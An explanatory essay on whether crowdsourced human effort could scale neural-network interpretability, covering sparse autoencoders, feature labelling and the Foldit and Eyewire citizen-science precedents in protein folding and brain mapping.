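# Could crowdsourced human effort scale interpretability?

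## What would a crowd be asked to do inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers design the training process but don't write the mechanisms it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases they don't understand those mechanisms either. Interpretability is the attempt to work them out. Researchers in much of the field break a network into parts, describe what each part does, and then test the descriptions. Describing and testing consist largely of looking at examples and deciding what they have in common, which seems like something a patient member of the public could do.

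The idea of dividing this work among many people predates today's large models. In 2020 the online journal Distill opened a collaboration to study InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 units, one unit at a time. The organisers considered this "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". They had in mind researchers and interested outsiders on a Slack channel. The task has since grown. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) split the activity of one layer of a commercial language model into as many as 34 million parts.

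### Neurons and features

A neuron is a computing unit in a neural network. It takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and passes on a single number, its activation. It is named after the nerve cells of the brain.

Some neurons are easy to describe. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Zoom In* that InceptionV1 contains neurons that each respond to curves at one particular angle. As the image rotates, one neuron gradually stops responding and the neuron for the next angle starts. Polysemantic neurons are harder to describe because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team found no hidden resemblance that would explain it. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one connection between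 them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine separately. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can represent A with the first neuron, B with the second, and C with an equal mix of both. Each neuron then responds to two unrelated concepts, but this causes few errors as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

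Crowding is not the only reason a neuron can have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron that helps predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with its own correct word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the other three can't be told apart, and the average prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

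So researchers moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity (a particular mix of neurons) that researchers take to represent one concept. In the two-neuron layer, C is a feature even though it has no neuron of its own. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, as Sharkey and colleagues admit, and researchers don't yet know whether models are really built out of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

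### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model while it processes one token (a word or a piece of one). The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one number for every feature in the dictionary:

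f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

W_e is a table of learned weights and b_e a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature whose total comes out negative is simply off. The decoder then rebuilds the original activity:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The equation takes the features that are on, multiplies each direction by that feature's strength, and adds the results to a fixed offset b_d. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

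‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term is the error of the rebuilt copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which charges for the total strength of all active features at a rate λ. (This is the simplest version. Others cap the number of active features directly.)

Suppose both neurons in the two-neuron layer have an activity of 1. This could mean that A and B are both present at strength 1, for a total of 2, or that C alone is present at strength √2, about 1.41. Both readings reproduce the activity perfectly, but the penalty favors C because its total strength is lower.

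If concepts are rare, C is usually the right guess, but it is wrong whenever A and B occurred together. Something similar happens in practice. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays off for "short" and "small" because narrower features activate on those words instead. They prove, for a simplified pair of features, that the standard penalty favours this arrangement. A labeller who wrote "words starting with S" would name the concept correctly but describe the feature wrongly.

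Even a flawless set of labels would leave some of the model undescribed. In the commercial model that Templeton and colleagues studied, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is few enough to read, but the activity rebuilt from the features explained only somewhat more than 65 per cent of the variation in the original. Sharkey and colleagues cite a harsher test, in which researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on rebuilt activity instead of the original. Its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

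### What a labeller sees

The features a sparse autoencoder produces have numbers but no names. A feature label, which many papers call an explanation, is a short description of what makes a neuron or feature active. To write one, a labeller reads the passages on which the feature was most active.

Jin and colleagues show a typical sheet. It lists fifteen snippets, strongest activation first, with the activating words marked. In the top snippet, the marked word is "round", describing a bowl, with an activation of 55.5. Next come a tube with a "circular" cross-section and "circular" features on the Moon, and a little further down, a "round" mosquito bite. The labeller must describe the pattern in one sentence of 30 words or fewer, neither too narrowly nor too broadly. A language model labelled this sheet, in effect, as words for round or circular shapes, including "cylindrical".

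The sheet then shows fifteen new snippets as a test, and a reader who has the label must pick out those on which the feature should be active. The snippets describing a watch with a circular bezel and a drawing of a Dalek with two big round holes are easy to judge. But another mentions the eleventh round of a 2020 sports series, and neither the label nor the fifteen original snippets make clear whether the feature responds to round shapes or to the word "round".

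Three people with high-school-level English did the same two tasks for 30 features, with nearly identical instructions, and each made 450 such predictions. For features like this one, the work does not require a degree in machine learning.

The choice of snippets limits what a labeller can learn about a feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) cuts each passage to at most 18 tokens on either side of the strongest one and marks any stretch that reaches 60 per cent of the peak. On the "round" sheet, the top fifteen snippets all peak above 40, so a weaker activation is visible only if it shares a snippet with a strong one, as "cylindrical" (16.75) does with "circular". Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A labeller who saw only the strongest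 snippets would miss those other bridges and attractions.

The public version of such a sheet is a feature page on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can search more than 50 million features and similar directions from open models. The page shows the label at the top left and the top-activating passages below, along with the feature's statistics. According to the site's guide, *SAE Features*, visitors can vote on a label, add their own, leave comments, or type in a sentence to see whether the feature responds. By typing in a sentence, a visitor could answer the question about the sports series in a few seconds.

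Most labels on these pages come from language models, and they vary in quality. The Neuronpedia page for one feature of GPT-2, a small model, has two labels that roughly agree. One is the phrase "on top", and the other is a concept "emphasized as being on top of another". The page for a feature of Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, has three conflicting labels. One is for the token "Gibbs", another is for a double percent sign in code, and the third is a jumble of topics ranging from Gibbs free energy to customer reviews. Neuronpedia shows no score for any of these labels.

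### Three jobs, and what they are for

Writing labels is the most obvious job for a crowd. Another is checking labels written by other people or by machines, and judging by the Gemma page, there seems to be plenty of that to do. Checking can involve much more than reading snippets. Olah and colleagues used seven kinds of evidence to check that the curve neurons in InceptionV1 really detect curves. They tried artificial images, rotated real ones, and eventually set the weights of a replacement detector by hand. A volunteer could rotate the images, but setting weights by hand requires a specialist.

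The remaining job is tracing circuits. A circuit is a set of features or neurons, and the connections between them, that together carry out one piece of a model's behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector uses the outputs of wheel and window detectors. Labels name the parts, but the person tracing the circuit still has to work out which parts influence which, and whether that influence matters to the final answer.

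Much of the interest in all three comes from safety audits, which investigate whether a model has dangerous or hidden tendencies, before or after its release. Anthropic, for example, audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues for looking inside a model because the model may hold information that its output doesn't reveal. Labelled features could help an auditor find where to look, since Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code. They also warn against reading much into this, because a model can represent the idea of lying without being deceptive. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that people working unassisted may fail to keep pace with the number of models and that expert auditors are hard to recruit, but it proposes using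 AI auditors rather than a crowd.

### Who the crowd would be

Volunteers take part unpaid, often through a game, and crowdworkers are paid per task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. This affects what a project can ask of them, because volunteers choose the project and can leave when it bores them, while crowdworkers will do dull tasks for a fee but may have no interest in the result. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) used Mechanical Turk workers to judge descriptions of neurons in image models, and concedes that they "are not experts and often make errors in labeling".

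People who lend a project their computer's idle time belong to neither group, because they contribute processing power but no judgement. Their computers could run a sparse autoencoder, or a language model that writes labels, but that would not count as human effort here.

### The comparison with Foldit and Eyewire

The usual precedents are Foldit, a game whose players work on the shapes of proteins, and Eyewire, a game whose players trace nerve cells through images of the retina. When The Transmitter's *Brain game* introduced Eyewire, it cited Foldit as proof that the approach works, which already extended the comparison from proteins to nerve cells. Whether the approach also extends to neural networks needs to be tested. One reason for doubt is that a nerve cell has a shape whether or not anyone traces it, whereas the features in a dictionary depend partly on the text that researchers used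 to train the autoencoder. Two crowds could carefully label two dictionaries of the same model and end up with different lists.

Whether the comparison holds depends on six conditions, and the three jobs may meet them to different degrees. Some failures can be fixed. For example, pay can keep people who would quit a game. Failure to meet the last condition can't be fixed, because if a machine does a job as well for less money, the crowd's skill hardly matters.

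- A trustworthy score. Players need to find out soon whether an answer was good, and the score must not reward labels that merely look right.
- Tasks that divide. One person can label one feature alone. It is less clear that anyone can trace a corner of a circuit without knowing the rest.
- Skill that can be taught. The "round" feature needs almost no training, but Anthropic describes the output of sparse autoencoders in general as something that trained researchers must interpret with care.
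- Errors that can be caught. In Eyewire several players map the same small cube of tissue and the project compares their work, according to *EyeWire Brain Mapping*. Written labels are harder to compare, since two correct ones may not share a word.
- People who stay. Eyewire's developers built their community deliberately, starting before the launch. A feature about round things may not hold anyone's attention for long.
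- No cheaper machine. Language models already label features in bulk, and the price may yet fall. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that a model trained to translate activations into English produced passable labels for some features, more cheaply than a frontier model would. Their appeal for outside help in the same post asks for benchmarks, code and a theory of why this works. It does not ask for labels.

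## What did Foldit players contribute to the protein folding problem?

Foldit players beat the leading software of 2010 on several protein puzzles and later designed new proteins that folded as intended in the laboratory. But it was AlphaFold, a program that Google DeepMind trained on laboratory data, that mostly solved the protein folding problem in 2020.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 standard kinds, whose order determines the shape the chain folds into. Biologists want to know the shape because the protein's function depends on it. Observing it takes difficult experiments, but the order of the amino acids is usually easy to obtain, so they would like to calculate the shape from the order. Koepnick's 2019 dissertation, *Protein design by citizen scientists*, treats this calculation as a search. A chain tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy, so a program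 needs a formula for the energy of any shape and a way to find the shape that minimises it. The formulas were already fairly good, and when a prediction failed, it was usually because the program had never tried the right shape.

### A search with people in it

Foldit grew out of Rosetta, a program from the laboratory of the biochemist David Baker at the University of Washington. Rosetta calculates the energy of a shape by adding up terms for the different forces in a protein:

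E = E_vdW + E_elec + E_Hbond + …

The first term penalises atoms that are too close together. The second covers electric charges, and the third covers hydrogen bonds, weak links that hold much of the structure in place. To find a shape with a low total energy, Rosetta rebuilds stretches of the chain from fragments, twists the backbone at random and rearranges the side chains (the groups that stick out from the backbone). It then adjusts the shape to reach the nearest energy minimum, and keeps or rejects the change depending on the energy.

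Baker's laboratory ran these searches on volunteers' home computers through Rosetta@home, whose screensaver showed the protein folding. In an interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls letters from volunteers who thought that the computer was doing a poor job and that they could do better. The laboratory and the university's game researchers released Foldit in 2008.

Foldit players make the choices that Rosetta made at random, and use the program's deterministic routines as tools (Cooper, Khatib and colleagues, 2010, *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*). "Shake" rearranges the side chains, "wiggle" adjusts the structure to lower its energy, and "rebuild" swaps in new fragments. Players can also pull on the chain directly, freeze a part they are happy with, or attach "rubber bands" that draw two parts together while an automatic tool runs. The score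 is the negative of the Rosetta energy, so a lower energy gives a higher score, and the game updates it as the player moves the chain.

Players don't need to know the chemistry behind the score. The game marks atoms that clash, empty spaces inside the protein, and hydrophobic (water-avoiding) parts that stick out when they belong in the core. Introductory levels teach the tools one by one.

For predicting structures, this score is about as trustworthy as a game's score can be. Cooper and colleagues note that the true structure almost always has a lower energy than any false one, so the right answer nearly always has the highest possible score. Finding that structure is hard because even a small protein can move in about a thousand independent ways, and the route to the best shape often leads through shapes that score much worse.

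### Ten blind puzzles

To test the players, Cooper and colleagues posted ten puzzles based on proteins whose structures nobody had yet made public. They compared the best-scoring player model for each with the best-scoring model from Rosetta's own "rebuild and refine" procedure, which began from the same starting models. The measure was the typical distance between matching atoms in the model and in the true structure once the two are laid over each other:

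RMSD = √( (1/N) Σ d_i² )

Here d_i is the distance for atom i, and N is the number of atoms. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre.

Cooper and colleagues judged that players did better than Rosetta on five puzzles and about equally well on three. On the other two, Rosetta's model was numerically closer, but both models were basically wrong. Most of the differences were small. By the distances they reported, the players' model was closer on six of the ten puzzles, but by more than 1 Å on only two of those.

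One of those two shows what people could do that the program couldn't. The protein has 99 amino acids, and part of its chain forms a sheet of strands lying side by side. In the starting model, which was 4.3 Å from the true structure, the strand at the edge of the sheet was swapped with its neighbour. To correct this, a player has to pull the strand out, which unravels much of the structure, and lay it back on the other side. Until the strand is back in place, the energy is worse than at the start.

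Cooper and colleagues reconstructed two hours of the winning player's work. The score fell as the player moved the strand, and rose above its old level only after the strand was in its new position and the player could refine the fit. The finished model was 1.4 Å from the true structure, while Rosetta never came within 2 Å. Rosetta produced some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energies were high. Its best-scoring model was further from the true structure (4.5 Å) than its starting model.

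Only 8 per cent of the players made the swap. This hardly matters for a project like Foldit, because the score immediately identifies the best model and the rest can be discarded.

In the other clear win, players chose the one of ten Rosetta starting models that was closest to the protein's true structure and improved it to within 1.8 Å of that structure. Rosetta, given the same ten models, reached 3.7 Å.

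Players did poorly when they started from an unfolded chain. In one such puzzle, the protein had only 36 amino acids, but the best-scoring player model was still 6.9 Å off the correct structure. The tools could produce the right shape, but an unfolded chain gave players little to see and correct. Cooper and colleagues concluded that people are better at repairing a partly correct model than at folding a protein from scratch.

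The game's best-known success came a year later, when players predicted the structure of a protein-cutting enzyme from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus. According to Koepnick, their model was accurate enough for crystallographers to determine the enzyme's structure, which they had been unable to solve for over a decade.

### Recipes

In 2009 Foldit's developers let players save a series of moves as a "recipe" that they could rerun and share. Over three and a half months in 2010, 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes a total of nearly 159,000 times, according to *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (Khatib, Cooper and colleagues, 2011).

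The most popular recipe was Blue Fuse, by a player called Vertex, which 180 people ran more than 24,000 times. It weakens the force that keeps atoms from overlapping to as little as 5 per cent of its normal strength, so the protein can pack more tightly than real atoms would allow. It then restores the force to full strength, which pushes the atoms apart, and repeats the cycle with milder cuts. At the end it keeps the lowest-energy shape it has found. Squeezing and relaxing the protein in this way can free it from a poor arrangement when small adjustments would not.

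Baker's laboratory had already developed almost the same method as Blue Fuse, called Fast Relax, but had not yet published it. Khatib and colleagues compared the two on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse was more efficient than Classic Relax, the routine Rosetta had used since 2002, but less efficient than Fast Relax. When they rewrote Fast Relax with the simplified tools available in the game, it performed worse than Blue Fuse in runs shorter than 200 seconds. Players ran Blue Fuse for 122 seconds on average.

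So the players had independently found the same method as professionals who had far more control over the software, and had adapted it to the time they were willing to wait. This is impressive, though Blue Fuse itself could add little to Rosetta, because its developers already had something stronger.

Vertex made Blue Fuse by modifying another player's recipe, Acid Tweeker, and other players then modified Blue Fuse. "We collaborate and compete at the same time," Vertex wrote in an email quoted in the University of Washington's *Paper uncovers power of Foldit gamers' strategies* (2011).

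In 2011, Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that produced a top model without human intervention. Players chose which recipe to run, on which part of the protein and at what stage, and the top players made those choices differently from everyone else. The need for these choices also made it hard to automate the players' methods, since a recipe that works well near the end of a puzzle may be useless at the beginning.

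### Designing proteins, and exploiting the score

Foldit later turned from predicting the shapes of natural proteins to designing new ones. The score was much less reliable for this. In prediction the sequence s is fixed, and the player looks for the shape x with the lowest energy E(s, x). A designer chooses the sequence as well, and needs one that prefers the intended shape to all others:

E(s, x) < E(s, x′) for every other shape x′

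The score measures only a design's energy in its intended shape. Suppose design A has an energy of −300 in its intended shape but −305 in some other shape, while design B has −280 in its intended shape and no lower than −250 in any other shape. A gets the higher score, but B will fold as planned.

*De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened when players tried to maximise the score anyway. Each puzzle began with an unfolded chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids, and players had a week to give it a shape and a sequence. Most of the early winners were long, stretched-out helices with excellent energies but no core to hold them in a single compact shape. The developers then added rules, including one that required a minimum share of the amino acids to be buried away from water and another that penalised large amino acids that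 touched too little of the rest of the protein. After that, the top designs became compact, and 6 of the first 12 that the laboratory made folded properly.

All of these were bundles of helices. Players had found that designs containing sheets scored lower, so those who wanted to win stopped trying sheets. The developers therefore limited helices to half of the protein. Players then produced a variety of mixed designs that looked just like the work of experts, but only 4 of the 37 that the laboratory tested held together.

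It took a long time to find out why. Koepnick and Haydon (2019), in a blog post also titled *Protein design by citizen scientists*, recall that the team announced the first mixed designs for testing in February 2015 and then had nothing further to announce for two years. Players found the clue when they noticed a discrepancy between some of the design tools. Rosetta was penalizing strained, unnatural bends in the backbone too lightly. Professionals had never run into the error because they built their proteins from pieces of natural ones, in which such bends are rare. Players didn't build proteins this way and used the bends constantly.

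The developers raised the penalty for strain, restricted players to 19 relaxed types of turn and added better tools for building the backbone. After that, 46 of 97 mixed designs folded, a higher rate than experts had previously reported for such designs. Across all rounds, 56 of 146 designs folded, and these had 20 different overall architectures, one of which nobody had seen in nature. The laboratory determined four of the structures in detail, and they were nearly identical to the players' models.

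The 146 designs were chosen from more than ten million models that players had produced, according to *Recent advances in de novo protein design* (Pan and Kortemme, 2021). Before testing a design, Koepnick and colleagues had Rosetta@home predict a structure from its sequence alone, and they rejected the design if another shape had an energy as low as the designed one's. This check covers the right-hand side of the inequality, which the players' score left out. The researchers took 96 of the 146 straight from the top of the rankings, without looking at them first.

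The correction to the energy formula is now standard in Rosetta, so it also helps people who have never played Foldit. It may be the players' most lasting contribution to protein science. Their pursuit of high scores led them to structures that the formula scored wrongly, and laboratory experiments revealed the error. A game about feature labels would need a similar independent test of whether its scores are right.

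### What AlphaFold changed

DeepMind began work on AlphaFold in 2018. It trained a neural network on amino acid sequences and their experimentally determined structures, and the program learned to predict a protein's shape directly from its sequence in minutes or hours. The second version dominated the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test in which programs predict structures that have not yet been released. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said then that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. AlphaFold has since produced more than 200 million predictions, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (2026). No crowd could have made that many predictions, given that Foldit players had a week to work on one protein.

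AlphaFold at first improved Foldit's design puzzles. In August 2021 the developers posted puzzle *2027*, which let players send a design to the game's server and get back AlphaFold's prediction of how it would fold. Players aimed for at least 80 per cent confidence in the prediction and at least 80 per cent similarity between the prediction and their design. They could now check whether their sequence favoured the shape they wanted, which the energy score had never let them do. In *The Neural Net Objective*, the staff member bkoep reported that successful designs tended to get higher confidence than failures. The energy score became much less important, and in *The AlphaFold prediction tool in Foldit* bkoep told players that once a design had a reasonable score and a good AlphaFold result, raising the score further was unlikely to improve the design.

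The design puzzles later ended too. In the forum thread *What Scientific Impact Has Foldit Had So Far?*, the player LociOiling writes that they stopped a few years ago, "as AI-based designs took over".

### Repairing structures and proposing drugs

In *Is FoltId still useful to scientists?*, a newcomer asked whether there was still any point in learning the game. A staff member said yes and described puzzles in which players correct errors in published structures or design small molecules that might become drugs.

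*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest that led to the repair puzzles. X-ray experiments on protein crystals produce a three-dimensional map of electron density, and somebody has to fit the atoms into it. When Foldit first displayed such maps, players ignored them because their usual strategies earned more points. They began to use the maps only after the developers made how well the atoms fit the map part of the score.

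The contest set 469 Foldit players against two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs, all working on the same yeast protein. A Foldit team produced the best model overall, though the researchers had trimmed the players' models to the parts that the best crystallographer had chosen to include. They did this because Foldit forced players to include parts of the chain that were too disordered to appear clearly in the map, which worsened the models' fit to the data. After trimming, the winning model fitted the data only marginally better than the crystallographer's. Its main advantage was better geometry, with fewer clashes between atoms.

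The results of the current puzzles follow the same pattern. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) covers 58 published structures, most of them hand-picked for their poor quality. Each puzzle was open for a week and drew about 80,000 solutions on average. Software grouped similar solutions, refined the best hundred and chose a winner. The researchers then ran PDB-REDO, an automatic repair service, on both the original structure and the players' version.

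Starting from the players' version gave better overall geometry in 43 of the 58 cases and worse geometry in 13. The fit to the experimental data, which crystallographers check against measurements held back from the refinement, showed no clear trend. It improved significantly in four cases and worsened significantly in four. This is roughly what one would expect, since Foldit's score strongly rewards good geometry and the structures were chosen because their geometry was poor.

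Some of the repairs probably still matter to biologists. In one yeast protein, part of the chain had been fitted to the map one step out of place. The players moved one amino acid by 3.2 Å. That amino acid is identical in all 1,522 related sequences in a database, which suggests that the protein can't work without it.

PDB-REDO now replaces its original model with a Foldit player's if the player's model passes an automatic comparison. LociOiling counted over 70 such entries in a databank of more than 180,000. People may soon be unnecessary even for this work, because some of the winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automatic tools.

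The drug puzzles address a problem that AlphaFold has not solved. Scientific American reports that researchers still struggle to predict how molecules will bind to a protein. In *Drugit*, Scott, Smethurst and colleagues (2025) asked players for molecules that would bind to VHL, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Known molecules bind tightly to VHL but do not enter cells easily, so the game gave points both for binding and for properties that would help a molecule enter cells.

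In the first round, players again found a gap in the score. It had no penalty for greasy molecules, and they produced far too many. The developers added a penalty, and the next round's molecules were in a much more sensible range.

Over ten weekly puzzles, players designed about 6,500 different molecules. Automatic filters cut these to 1,073. Chemists then reviewed them with further software, altered more than 90, and shortlisted 19. After laboratory tests on these molecules and related compounds, the team confirmed one that binds to the protein, and a crystal structure showed that it binds much as its designer intended. It binds weakly, occupying half of the protein at a concentration of about 182 micromolar, compared with less than 10 micromolar for the molecule that players started from. However, that starting molecule had already been through long optimisation, and the new one gives chemists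 a different core to build on.

The designer, a player called Nicm25, had no formal training in medicinal chemistry. Six of the 19 shortlisted molecules came from an experienced medicinal chemist on the project who had played in his spare time, and none of those six bound. A single success is little evidence of whether amateurs are better at designing these molecules. The score's failure to single out the successful molecule is more informative. Scott and colleagues found that the Rosetta energy was only weakly related to whether a molecule would bind, and the shortlisted molecules were generally not the best-scoring ones of their rounds. Experts did most of the picking in Drugit, whereas in 2010 the score could pick the best model out of thousands without an expert.

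### The players who produced the best results

Foldit has attracted many people, but only a few of them produced the results that scientists used. Cooper and colleagues credited more than 57,000 players in 2010. In the repair study, a single player, Galaxie, won ten of the 58 puzzles. In Drugit, 333 people opened the puzzles and 160 contributed at least one new molecule, and the number of molecules per person fell by about half with every 17 places down the ranking. A team produced the winning model in the 2016 contest, but one member made most of the moves.

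Success was spread more evenly among players in the design study. Its 56 successful proteins came from 36 players, which Koepnick and colleagues take as a sign that success did not depend on one or two exceptional people. Those 36 were still a small fraction of the 3,302 who took part in design puzzles, though more players might have succeeded if the laboratory had been able to test more than 146 designs.

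Few of the best players were biochemists. HHMI, the medical research institute that helps fund Baker's work, reported that the top five solo players whom the team contacted had no more than high-school biochemistry. Koepnick later surveyed design players, and 43 per cent of the 324 who replied said that most of what they knew about proteins came from Foldit. Players' skill also carried over from one task to another, with a correlation of 0.84 between their rankings in prediction and in design. Nicm25 had played from 2011 to 2015 and resumed in 2020, well before the VHL puzzles began.

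Players learned the basics from the introductory levels and the rest from long practice and other players. Shared recipes let everyone use the best players' methods, which *Analysis of Social Gameplay Macros* (2011) presents as a way to raise the whole community's skill. Within teams, some players specialised in opening moves and others in the final polishing.

Bauer (2019), in *Understanding Problem Solving and Collaboration in Open-Ended Environments*, used the game's logs to find out what set the stronger players apart. They explored more alternatives and more often escaped from shapes that looked good but were dead ends, as the winner of the strand-swap puzzle had done. Joining a group moderately improved a player's own results. A group's results were most closely tied to its members' individual and collaborative skill. How much members refined one another's solutions also predicted the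 group's performance, far better than its size or the number of solutions it pursued in parallel.

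## How did Eyewire divide up brain mapping, and why did later projects need fewer volunteers?

Eyewire divided the mapping of nerve cells into short tasks, gave each task to several volunteers and combined their answers by vote. Later projects map many times more cells with far fewer people, mainly because software now leaves far fewer mistakes to correct. Most of these people are trained and paid.

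A nerve cell has long, thin branches that connect it to other cells. To map the connections, researchers photograph a piece of tissue layer by layer with an electron microscope and follow each branch from one image to the next. This used to be very slow. *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* (Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2013 study of a block of mouse retina 0.1 mm on each side. Mapping its roughly 1,000 nerve cells took 20,000 hours of human labour, or about 20 hours per cell, even though software did most of the reconstruction.

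### One cube at a time

Eyewire opened to the public in December 2012. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (Kim, Greene and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked. The researchers traced the boundaries between cells by hand in small parts of an existing set of mouse retina images, and trained a neural network to find the boundaries in the rest. Another program then divided the images along those boundaries, a step called segmentation. This split each cell into many fragments, which people had to join up.

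A player receives a cube of tissue 256 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side. A few fragments of one cell, the "seed", are already coloured. The player moves a flat slice back and forth through the cube, looks for places where the same cell continues, and clicks on them. Each click colours a whole fragment, which is much faster than painting the cell by hand. When the player can find no more of the cell, they submit the cube and receive a score.

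Foldit could use an energy formula to score a shape that nobody had seen before. Eyewire had no comparable way to score a new cube, because the correct colouring was what the researchers wanted to find out. It therefore gave each cube to several players, typically 5 to 10, and awarded high scores to those who coloured the same fragments as the others. Kim and colleagues argue that rewarding agreement is usually the same as rewarding accuracy.

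The players' answers also determined the map. Eyewire held a separate vote on every fragment, in which less accurate players had less weight. Each week it calculated a player's accuracy by comparing their work with the final, expert-corrected version of the same cells, using two measures:

precision = volume coloured correctly / all the volume the player coloured

recall = volume coloured correctly / all the volume that belongs to the cell

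Suppose the cell takes up 100 units of volume in a cube, and a player colours 90 units, of which 80 belong to the cell. The player's precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and their recall is 80/100, or 0.80. Straying into a neighbouring cell lowers precision, and missing a branch lowers recall. Kim and colleagues plotted both measures for 5,881 players on one cell. The combined answer was much more accurate than any individual's, though they don't give a number for its accuracy and describe the weighting rule only in words.

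### From cubes to whole cells

After the vote, a program looks for places where the coloured branches leave the cube. Each exit becomes the seed of a new cube, which joins a queue. The map of the cell grows this way, and one cell can take thousands of cubes. Players don't have to coordinate, because only the seed passes from one cube to the next.

However, mistakes also pass from one cube to the next. If players in one cube vote to include part of a neighbouring cell, players in the next cube will colour that neighbour perfectly and agree with one another, so the error will stay hidden. Eyewire therefore showed the whole cell in three dimensions as it was being built, which made a false branch obvious once it was long enough. Players reported such branches by chat or email, and laboratory staff, who shared an account called GrimReaper, could overrule the vote and cut the branch off.

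Voting also fails when most players make the same mistake. This could happen with starburst amacrine cells, whose branches are so thin that they can seem to end when they don't. Novices tended to stop at these apparent endings, while experts kept searching because they knew that most cubes contain no real ending. In a cube where most players were novices, the novices would have won the vote and also scored well, because the score rewarded agreement. Eyewire let players work on starburst cells only after they had passed a series of training cubes, and GrimReaper then had to correct just 8 per cent of the starburst cubes.

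The method did not work for bipolar cells, which carry signals from the eye's light receptors to deeper layers of the retina. These cells had irregular shapes and had stained poorly, and neither volunteers nor laboratory experts could trace them accurately within such small cubes. Paid laboratory workers traced them instead, in blocks about 100 times larger, with two people to a block. The workers trained for 40 to 50 hours before their tracings counted. A task small enough for a casual player may leave out what the player needs to see, and in this case no amount of voting could make up for it.

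Even ordinary cubes took practice. Among 208 players who had each submitted at least 500, accuracy kept improving over hundreds of cubes, or tens of hours. More than 100,000 people had registered, but the top 100 completed about half of all cubes. Kim and colleagues wrote that their experience did not support replacing experts with the "wisdom of the crowd". They thought a crowd does well when it gives more influence to its own experts and helps other members become experts.

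### What the retina map showed

Nearly 2,200 players contributed to the 2014 study, according to Scientific American's *Online Gamers Help Crack Mystery of How Eyes Sense Motion*. Biologists had known for 50 years that some cells in the retina respond only to movement in one direction, but they didn't know how. Each branch of a starburst cell responds more strongly to something moving from the cell body towards the branch's tip than to something moving the other way. The bipolar cells that send it signals respond equally to both directions.

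Kim and colleagues measured where different types of bipolar cell touch the starburst branches. BC2 cells mostly touch them near the cell body, and BC3a cells mostly further out. Earlier experiments had shown that BC2 responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than BC3a.

This delay could explain the preference. Suppose BC2 is 75 milliseconds slower than BC3a, and an object also takes 75 milliseconds to pass from the BC2 contacts to the BC3a contacts. When the object moves outwards, it passes the BC2 contacts first, so both signals arrive together 75 milliseconds later and produce a strong response. When it moves inwards, the BC3a signal arrives immediately and the BC2 signal arrives 150 milliseconds later, too far apart to combine.

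The stain in these images did not show synapses, the junctions where nerve cells signal to each other, so the researchers had to use the area of contact between cells instead. Sebastian Seung, who led the work, said at the time that only experiments could prove the explanation right. Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, later found support for the explanation in the chemical signals that starburst branches receive.

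Volunteers reconstructed 29 of the 79 starburst cells. Laboratory workers also reconstructed nine of those 29, along with the other 50 starburst cells and all 195 bipolar cells.

### From colouring to proofreading

As segmentation improved, it made sense to let the software assemble a whole cell and have people correct the result, which is called proofreading. Proofreaders look for splits, where the software has cut off part of a cell, and mergers, where it has joined two cells.

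*Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity* (Wanner and Vishwanathan, 2018) describes an early version from work on the zebrafish brain. One experienced player corrected a cell, a second checked those corrections and could overrule them, and an expert with more than 5,000 hours of practice gave final approval. Each cell therefore needed three people, whereas Eyewire had needed 5 to 10 for every cube. They finished three or four cells a day.

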